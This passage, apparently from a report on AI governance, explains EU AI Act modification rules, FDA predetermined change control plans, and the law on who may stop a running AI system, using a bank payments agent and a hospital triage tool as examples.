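The records also belong to the organisation that made the decision. The bank could give the customer a signed receipt containing the hash of her record at the time of the decision, so that she could detect a later change. She would still need a right to a hearing. US agencies must, where appropriate, offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but a chief AI officer may waive this OMB safeguard.

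### When a change needs outside approval

Some laws require an outside check before a system changes. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

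The hospital's triage system is a better example here than the payments agent, because the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from its rule on credit scoring. Correcting a typing error in the triage policy would not be a substantial modification. An override that lets the system rank patients without blood results might be, unless the provider had assessed this in advance. Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)* gives retraining on new data as an example of a substantial modification, which is too broad because a provider can plan for retraining in the original assessment.

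It is still unclear which changes count as a substantial modification. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on this, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that officials were still developing them. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, the rules do not apply to listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, or to AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

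US law lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. For AI devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need one.

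For example, a plan might let the maker of a triage tool retrain it on new hospitals' data as long as it still detects at least 95% of urgent cases in a fixed test. The maker could build that condition into its signing process, so that its server signs a new model only after the model passes. This is faster than asking the regulator each time, and the limits come from outside the company. But the maker runs the tests, so the regulator depends on the maker's honesty and on the quality of the test data. The plan also won't cover an emergency that nobody foresaw.

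### Who may stop a running system

There is much less law on stopping AI systems. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding requirements to stop, or to be able to stop, in only seven. Three of these apply to systems already running: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one.

The EU Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, but none of them can press the button. The organisation therefore decides whether its own use of the system should stop, much as the bank's signers decide whether to renew their own override. In Vietnam, the authorities can themselves require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

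No US law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. In June 2026 the government used export controls instead, ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored them worldwide on 1 July. The company disputed whether the government had good grounds for the order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order certain developers to stop a system after a defined incident.

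Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. A means of stopping it was available in 340 of those cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The share that lacked authority depends partly on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For autonomous systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A bank that runs AI agents should therefore not assume that permission is all it would need to stop them.

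The 340 unused stops are the more useful warning for signers. Perez describes a man who became trapped on an escalator near Boston in February 2026, while passers-by went more than twenty minutes without pressing the emergency button. He died ten days later. Nobody there was responsible for stopping the machine, although anyone could have done it. If all five of the bank's signers may stop the payments agent, the bank should also make one of them responsible each day for stopping it when necessary.

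Perez points out that payments an agent has already placed can still go through after its model shuts down, and that cutting the power may destroy the records that investigators need. None of the 40 instruments fully specifies what to preserve or when a system may restart. The bank can use the signed stop order to list the payments to cancel and the records to keep, and to state who may restart the agent and what evidence they need first.
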